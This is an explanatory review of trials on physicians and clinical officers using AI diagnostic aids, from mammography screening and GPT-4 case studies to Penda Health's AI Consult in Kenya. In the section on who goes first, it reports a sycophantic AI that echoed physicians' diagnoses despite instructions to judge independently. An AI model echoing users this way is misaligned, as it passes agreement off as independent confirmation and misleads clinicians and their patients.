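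Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. Groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. This is consistent with how independent evidence combines. But pooling separate diagnoses is a different task from deciding whether to accept an AI's advice, and the cases were written descriptions, not patients in a clinic.

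In ScreenTrustCAD, a screening study, the AI alone found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, while the AI and one radiologist together found 4 percent more, or about 6 percent more than the AI alone. This suggests that a radiologist can add something to a screening AI that is roughly as good as two radiologists. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could be much smaller, and a second reader can always find more cancers by flagging more scans.

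### Does following advice show trust?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that counting how often people follow an AI's advice is too narrow a measure. In its example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter from an approaching storm, and the hiker slips and is hurt. A researcher scoring the advice would record well-placed trust and miss the real problem, which was that the hiker asked about distance when shelter mattered more.

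According to the paper, matching trust to accuracy makes sense for well-defined problems with known options and a right answer, but not when people are still working out what they want or what their options are. Reading a mammogram is closer to the well-defined kind, since a biopsy can usually establish whether a suspicious spot is cancer. Deciding whether a woman will be better off knowing about a very slow-growing cancer is much less well defined, and a reader's accuracy score can't settle it.

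Even for well-defined problems, following advice is a poor measure of trust. A radiologist who recalls a woman after the AI flags her scan may have seen the tumour before looking at the AI's mark. In MASAI, the radiologist may also have been following the instruction about the highest-risk group. Radiologists recalled 38.9 percent of the women in that group, which is useful information about the procedure but doesn't measure the radiologists' trust in the AI.

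A better method is to record each person's answer before and after the AI's advice and count how often a change corrects an error or introduces one. MASAI's procedure would not quite allow this, because radiologists already knew the AI's score when they first read the scan, although they had not yet seen its marks. This method still measures reliance rather than trust, but reliance is what affects the patient, and it is more useful to know for most safety questions.

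Some researchers have proposed a stricter mathematical standard, which compares people's decisions with the best ones they could have made from the same information. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues in reply that this works only once the goals and options are settled. Those are mostly settled for reading mammograms, so the standard would be useful there, but it would still leave the meaning of "trust" unclear. Kong and colleagues use "trust" to mean the weight people gave the AI in ChatBench, but they inferred that weight entirely from people's answers. Some people who seemed to give the AI little weight may have distrusted it, while others may just not have read its explanation.

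## Physicians diagnosing with a language model

A language model such as GPT-4 can write out a diagnosis, explain it and answer questions about it, whereas a mammography AI gives a score and a few marks. In the first well-known trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses. Later trials, most of which gave physicians the AI's assessment in a set format, found clear gains. But physicians sometimes abandoned a correct answer because the AI gave a wrong one, and they often ignored the AI when it was right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases.

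### Access to GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score per case was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4.

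The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, and it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. That figure is imprecise (interval 2 to 30 points) because it comes from three runs through the same six cases.

The scoring probably favoured the AI a little. Each case was worth 19 points, with up to 15 for naming three plausible diagnoses and listing the findings for and against each. The final diagnosis and the next steps earned at most two points each. An AI that writes out every relevant finding will therefore score well, and a busy physician who reaches the same diagnosis may score lower for writing less.

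Still, the physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it outscored them. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it. The researchers had refined their own prompts over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no training and could type whatever they liked. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used it at most once before.

### A scripted exchange of opinions

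Some of the same researchers then tried to remove that obstacle. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed routine. The physician and the AI each assess the case. The AI then lists where they agree and disagree, with brief comments for and against each diagnosis, and the physician can question it before giving a final answer.

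The trial randomly assigned 70 physicians to one of two orders. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise them. The average score was 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when it went second and 75 percent without it. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 90, which seems to be the median.)

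The study had no group that worked entirely without the AI. The 75 percent comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's. Some of that group's 7-point gain might therefore have come from looking at each case a second time rather than from the AI's advice. Physicians may also put less effort into an answer that they know they can change.

A trial with kidney cases suggests that the second problem can be large. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, named up to three possible diagnoses per case. Those who never saw the AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time. Those in the AI group included it 25.4 percent of the time before they saw suggestions from GPT-5, a later model,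 and 57.5 percent afterwards. The AI appears to add 32 percentage points when compared with the group's own first answers, but 20 when compared with the separate group.

Everett and colleagues' result is probably not inflated much. Their 75 percent is close to the 74 percent in the earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring and had a proper control group.

It is less clear whether the forced comparison of opinions caused the improvement. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the exchange, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But unlike the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, theirs had to paste in the whole case, and fewer of them were new to AI. The AI-first group also scored at least as well as the second-opinion group, even though it could choose whether to look at the list of agreements and disagreements, which the second-opinion group saw automatically.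 To test the comparison itself, researchers would have to give one group the AI's full assessment of each case without the list.

The exchange also made some answers worse. Everett and colleagues separately scored the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. In the second-opinion group, these scores rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12, or 8 percent. In 11 of those 12 cases, the score fell by one point out of four.

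### Who should go first?

The usual argument for having physicians form a view before consulting the AI is that people stick too closely to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Sánchez recommends this order. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically said they formed their own view and then asked the AI to check it. One said they let the AI inspire them but did not let it persuade them.

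The AI can anchor on the physician too. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group, matched so that both sets covered the same cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48 percent of the time when the AI went second, compared with 3 percent when it went first. The next steps matched completely 52 percent of the time when the AI went second and 24 percent when it went first. The AI had explicit instructions to disregard the physician's answers while making its own assessment, but those answers were in the same conversation, and the instructions did not always work.

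One likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

A second opinion is much less useful if it just echoes the first. In the earlier example, the radiologist was right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, and when they agreed independently, they were about 95 percent likely to be right. If the AI just copies the radiologist, their shared answer is only 70 percent likely to be right, the same as hers alone. She may not realise this, because an echo and an independent agreement look the same on the screen. In the Everett trial, over 95 percent of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

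A hospital could avoid both kinds of anchoring by giving the AI the case in a separate conversation, without the physician's answer, and hiding the AI's answer until the physician has committed to their own. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but ScreenTrustCAD used a similar one with mammograms.

The trial gives no strong reason to prefer either order. The overall difference was 3 points in favour of the AI going first (interval from 1.7 worse to 7.6 better), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. The AI-first group did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. But an AI-first routine may look best when the AI is usually right, as it was here, and do more harm when it is wrong. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which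 clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other. This supports having both opinions available together, but doesn't settle which should come first.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone included the right diagnosis 77.1 percent of the time, far more often than the physicians who had its suggestions. Most of the gap came from advice the physicians did not take. They corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right.

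By contrast, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 seem to include many cases in which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. Still, in this trial, ignoring the AI clearly hurt physicians' accuracy far more than trusting it did.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong advice affects physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o available if they wanted it. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically.

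Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9 percent, and those whose advice contained errors in half their cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages understate the effect because they include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, and physicians diagnosed only about 62 percent of them correctly. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

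The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Like the mammogram experiment on wrong advice, it compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so it can't show that physicians would have done better without the AI.

The trial can't show whether training works, because everyone in it was trained. The same is true of a more encouraging trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which physicians scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent with conventional resources. Both groups had the training, so the 27.5-point adjusted difference measures the effect of the AI on trained physicians, not the effect of training. The researchers nevertheless take the result as evidence that physicians need AI education, and Bentegeac and colleagues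 cite it in support of preparing users. The gain was much larger than the 2 points Goh and colleagues found, perhaps because of the training, or perhaps because physicians who score 43 percent without the AI have more room to improve than those who score 74. Distinguishing these explanations would require a trial that gives the same AI to trained and untrained physicians.

### A warning light from other models

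The Pakistani researchers next tried to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again gave physicians six cases, with planted errors in three. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and the 72 physicians all had some training in AI. They needed at least 10 hours of it, according to the trial's registration, which DecenTrialz copied under the same title.

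Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The other half also saw two additions described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a rating of the advice on the current case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

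This safeguard has better trial support than any of the others because the researchers randomly assigned the safeguard itself, which nobody did for training or for the forced comparison of opinions. The trial doesn't show which of the two additions helped, but the case-specific rating seems much more likely, because knowing that an AI is right 90 percent of the time doesn't help a physician tell which answers are wrong.

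The planted errors may have made the warning look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Researchers put them into ChatGPT's advice, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. Natural errors could be harder to catch, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may make the same mistakes. If they all overlook the same rare disease, the light will be green, which would be another case of counting shared evidence more than once.

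Errors were also extremely common in the trial, affecting half the cases. Suppose a warning light turns red for 90 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of right advice. If half the advice is wrong, nine out of ten red lights are correct. If only one piece of advice in 50 is wrong, then out of 1,000 cases, 18 wrong answers and 98 right ones get a red light, so more than five out of six red lights are false alarms. That many false alarms would risk causing alert fatigue.

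### Reasons, lists and citations

Another possible safeguard is to have the AI explain itself, so that physicians can check its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats:

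| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Gain over radiologists without AI (points) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 30.6 |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65 (first on the list) | 2.5 | 80.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

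Their own figures give that explanation little support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw almost none. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8 percent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0 percent of the time if it was flawed. If they had been checking the steps, one would expect them to follow it less often when the reasoning was flawed.

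GPT-4 gave better answers when it worked step by step, which may more simply explain much of the gain. An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were right still favoured the step-by-step format, but the advantage disappeared on cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with the step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 percent with the list.

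The result for lists is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses from the AI looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. Physicians routinely list several possible diagnoses themselves to avoid fixing on one too early, so a list from the AI should have helped.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

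What they did with the AI's advice depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, AI right: changed to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving an answer correct. When the AI was wrong, no passage could have proved its answer correct, but when physicians thought one did, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

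The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a physician who already finds the AI's answer convincing is more likely to see support for it in a vague passage. The physicians were told to judge the answer and the passage separately, but that is hard. Even so, having to judge each source before deciding did not reliably protect them, and a physician on a busy ward would probably check less carefully.

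Other studies also give little reason to rely on an AI's explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of AI help, and step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

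### Advice during a live consultation

In the trials so far, the physician received a finished description of the patient. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI that gives advice while the physician is still asking questions. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In a random selection of these, a separate AI transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, further questions and examinations to consider.

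Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 percent without it. The right diagnosis came first in 57.0 percent with the AI and 47.8 percent without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the AI, or 35 seconds on average.

To measure how often wrong advice misled physicians, the researchers also ran the AI in the background of the unassisted consultations, without showing its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion put forward the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). Physicians who could not see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40 percent). Some cases are misleading to both people and AI, so only the difference between the two groups suggests over-reliance,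 and that difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison is also a reason to be cautious about the 80 percent figure from the experiment with lists, because some of those radiologists would probably have chosen the same wrong diagnosis without any help.

The 12-point gain probably overstates the benefit in a clinic. The cases were deliberately difficult, and physicians in both conditions could not consult websites, guidelines or colleagues. In practice, a physician without the AI would look things up. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

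The gain also appeared to be concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, at about 44 points, while physicians did about 8 points worse with the AI in the easiest quarter. This pattern is plausible, but the researchers measured difficulty by how often physicians in this trial got a case wrong without the AI. Some cases looked hard only by chance, and regression to the mean would make them look easier in the condition with the AI and would make the easy cases look harder.

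### What written cases leave out

Much of a physician's work is done before an AI reads a written case. Someone has already decided which symptoms matter, examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what turned out to be irrelevant. The AI reads a tidy summary much like those in the textbooks and exam questions it was trained on. In a clinic, the patient may forget to mention a medicine, which will then be missing from the prompt.

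The simulated consultations give some indication of how much this matters. The assistant had only the conversation to work from, so it depended on the physician to ask the right questions. It was not clearly better than the physicians on its own, whereas the AI alone was well ahead in the written trials by Goh, Bentegeac and their colleagues. The setting may not be the only reason for this difference, because the consultation assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, chosen partly for speed. Still, an AI's lead on written cases may not carry over in full to a consultation room.

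Written cases also cannot show whether a better diagnosis helps the patient. A wrong first guess often does no harm because the physician orders a test that corrects it, or because the patient gets better anyway. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with real patients in Kenya that found no significant reduction in treatment failures. Physicians face no consequences for their answers to a written case. With a real patient, they might check an AI's answer more carefully, or less carefully if many others are waiting.

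All the models in these trials have since been overtaken by newer ones. Most of the trials used versions of GPT-4, and the newest model tested was ChatGPT-5.1. Current models make fewer mistakes, so physicians should benefit more on average from following their advice than in these trials, and ignoring good advice should do more harm. Wrong advice should be much rarer than three cases in six, but physicians may then stop looking for it, as pilots do with automation that almost never fails.

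## An AI that checks clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during patient visits and warn of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors, as far as reviewers could tell from the records. But a randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients, and clinicians often did not follow advice that experts considered sound.

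Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### How a check works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The clinician fills in the patient's electronic record as usual, with fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician leaves one of these fields, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, along with instructions that summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of what should trigger each colour of alert. The model returns a colour,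 a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a problem that could endanger the patient. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the record, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

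In one visit that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a 17-month-old child had stopped vomiting after treatment the day before but had developed diarrhoea that morning. The clinician found no dehydration, and a stool test showed no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that kills certain parasites and bacteria.

The metronidazole triggered a red alert. According to the alert, the drug was not appropriate for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a parasite, and the clinician should stop it, continue the salts and zinc, and tell the mother which signs of dehydration to watch for. The clinician removed the metronidazole and added advice to keep breastfeeding, but the final record doesn't mention the warning signs, so the clinician may have followed only some of the alert's recommendations.

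The AI works much like a Do-Confirm checklist, because the clinician decides first and the AI checks afterwards. Its red alert also requires a response, which the autothrottle on Asiana 214 did not. But clicking to close a pop-up doesn't show that the clinician has understood the message, or even read it, just as a bare "yes" doesn't show that someone has understood a spoken order.

### What Penda learned from earlier versions

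The first version of Penda's tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits, but that figure may be too high. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months, based on system logs. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of visit.

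Clinicians were less likely to ask the AI for advice when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who has missed something but feels confident has no reason to ask. Penda therefore made the next version check every visit automatically.

Timing was the next problem. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Running the check as the clinician leaves each field gives the advice earlier, when the plan is easier to change. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

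Penda then had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. In early tests, the system gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to provide them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis. A fault also caused repeated alerts. When a clinician closed one, the system checked whatever they were halfway through typing, and the unfinished note could set off another.

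All of these problems could cause alert fatigue, and the redesign reduced them but did not remove the risk. When Penda introduced the new version, about 45 percent of visits still had a red alert on the first draft of at least one part of the record. A clinician who sees five or six patients an hour would get red alerts in two or three of those visits, which makes it hard to treat each alert as an emergency.

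Showing fewer alerts would also remove some useful warnings. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but his high heart rate triggered a yellow alert, which prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri believes she would otherwise have missed it. If Penda had kept only the red alerts, she would have received no warning. She also says that the advice is helpful only about half the time, although it is seldom wrong.

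The colours do carry some information. For the 2025 study, physicians reviewed records without knowing about AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared their ratings with the last colour the software gave for the same part of the visit. The comparison includes visits in which the software ran silently and the clinician saw no alerts:

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error (%) | Visits with a treatment error (%) |
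| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46.2 | 68.1 |
| Yellow | 35.3 | 54.0 |
| Green | 20.5 | 33.6 |

A third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error, so a clinician who takes green to mean there is no error will often be wrong. More than half of the visits that ended in red for diagnosis had no diagnostic error. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, so the model has to get better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

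### Fewer errors in the records

The 2025 study was part of Penda's introduction of the new version. From 30 January to 18 April, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had AI Consult. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. The physicians judged errors by a fairly strict standard. For example, they counted prescribing any antibiotic without a documented reason as an error.

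The word "documented" matters because the physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes. If a clinician sees an infected throat and prescribes the right antibiotic but forgets to describe the throat in the notes, the prescription looks like an error. If AI Consult prompts the clinician to add the description, the error disappears, but the patient gets the same treatment. The case of the child with diarrhoea shows that the alerts also changed some prescriptions, but the study can't separate the effect of better treatment from that of better notes.

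OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper. The company also selected the physicians and helped with the analysis. The physicians did not know which visits used the AI, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, but that involvement is still a good reason to want an independent test.

The AI had little effect at first. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, which could easily have been chance. At the start, clinicians with the AI and clinicians without it both left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, even though those without it couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the system faster and more reliable, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked. The share of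 visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Michigan's intensive-care programme had used similar methods, with local leaders in each unit and monthly infection figures.

Clinicians with the AI also began to write better first drafts. The share of visits with a red alert on the first draft fell from 45 to 35 percent in their group and stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Korom and colleagues think that clinicians learned from the alerts to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers feared after the Polish colonoscopy study. This is plausible, but the same AI gave the advice and judged the drafts, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Nobody tested how well they worked after the AI was taken away.

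The checks may also add to the time clinicians spend on each visit. The median was 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial it was 11 minutes in both groups.

### The randomised trial

The trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which patients were in which group. Researchers counted a treatment failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

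Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 percent interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw figures make the AI look slightly harmful, but the adjusted estimate suggests it reduced failures by about a quarter. Neither difference was statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, while NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23 percent decrease.

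Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when one group has more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the AI reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
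| Both clinics together | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |

The AI looks worse overall only because half of its patients, compared with a quarter of the other patients, were at the clinic where people were sicker. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had the same kind of imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the AI and 401 saw clinicians without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. The 2025 study had divided the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial's paper doesn't describe doing this. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw comparison would make the AI look less effective than it was. A few clinicians with the AI who saw many patients and had unusually high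 failure rates could have the same effect.

The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, and it was the trial's main result. But it depends heavily on the statistical model, because some clinics offer almost no direct comparison. At Kawangware, for example, only 24 patients were treated without the AI, and a failure rate of 2 percent would mean about 0.5 expected failures among them. The researchers also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the AI. These estimates are not independent, because the model pulls each one towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate results.

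The trial found clearer improvements in the records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans from 2,000 visits. For each of the three, the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher when the clinician had the AI. This supports the 2025 findings. This time the Gates Foundation paid for the research and OpenAI had no part in the analysis, though OpenAI did give Penda technical help and computing credits for building the tool. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

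These ratings may also partly reflect better writing, since clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Measures of what clinicians did showed less change. With the AI, they prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of patients with a high fever, compared with 79 percent without it, and the panel found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the AI. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

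### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' responses unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases.

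Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it, presumably only part in most cases. The percentages don't show how much the parts they left out mattered, because following part of the advice could mean stopping a dangerous drug but forgetting to record advice about warning signs, or recording the warning signs but continuing to prescribe the drug.

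The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. Its members saw the AI's advice when they judged each response, and this may have anchored them to it. In the 2025 study, physicians who did not see the advice found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended in red for diagnosis. Those physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. It would be more informative if experts decided on the right treatment before seeing the AI's advice.

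The problem is probably real, even if the panel exaggerated it. Under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, is the counterpart of automation bias. Specialists in the trial with kidney cases also often kept a wrong diagnosis after GPT-5 suggested the right one. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because a clinician who ignores good advice does what they would have done without the AI, and nobody blames the AI for the result.

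During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts were not reliably visible that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit that also triggered several red alerts. Reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

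In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the earlier version for advice. In 62 percent of those visits, the clinicians changed nothing afterwards. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22 percent of the advice that would have made a risky plan safer, but 58 percent of the harmful advice appeared in the final record.

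A later check of the most serious cases suggests that a habit of sticking with the first decision could explain both percentages, without clinicians preferring bad advice to good. In most of those cases, the AI had failed to object to a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than recommending something new. A clinician can "follow" that sort of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan.

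Clinicians sometimes had better reasons for ignoring advice. They told Obong’o and colleagues that the earlier version recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and tests their clinics did not usually offer. In one case, it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Such mistakes were uncommon, but they made clinicians trust the rest of the advice less. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing an injection even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

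### Why patients did not clearly do better

Treatment failures were rare, which limited what the trial could detect. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent. As in Ontario, the result makes a halving unlikely, but a smaller benefit is still possible. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths. Treatment failures are more common, so a smaller trial might be enough to detect a change in them. A standard calculation using the researchers' assumptions about clustering and dropout gives roughly 36,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent,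 about four times the size of this trial. A trial that large would be expensive, but not unreasonable for a tool that costs four US cents per patient to run.

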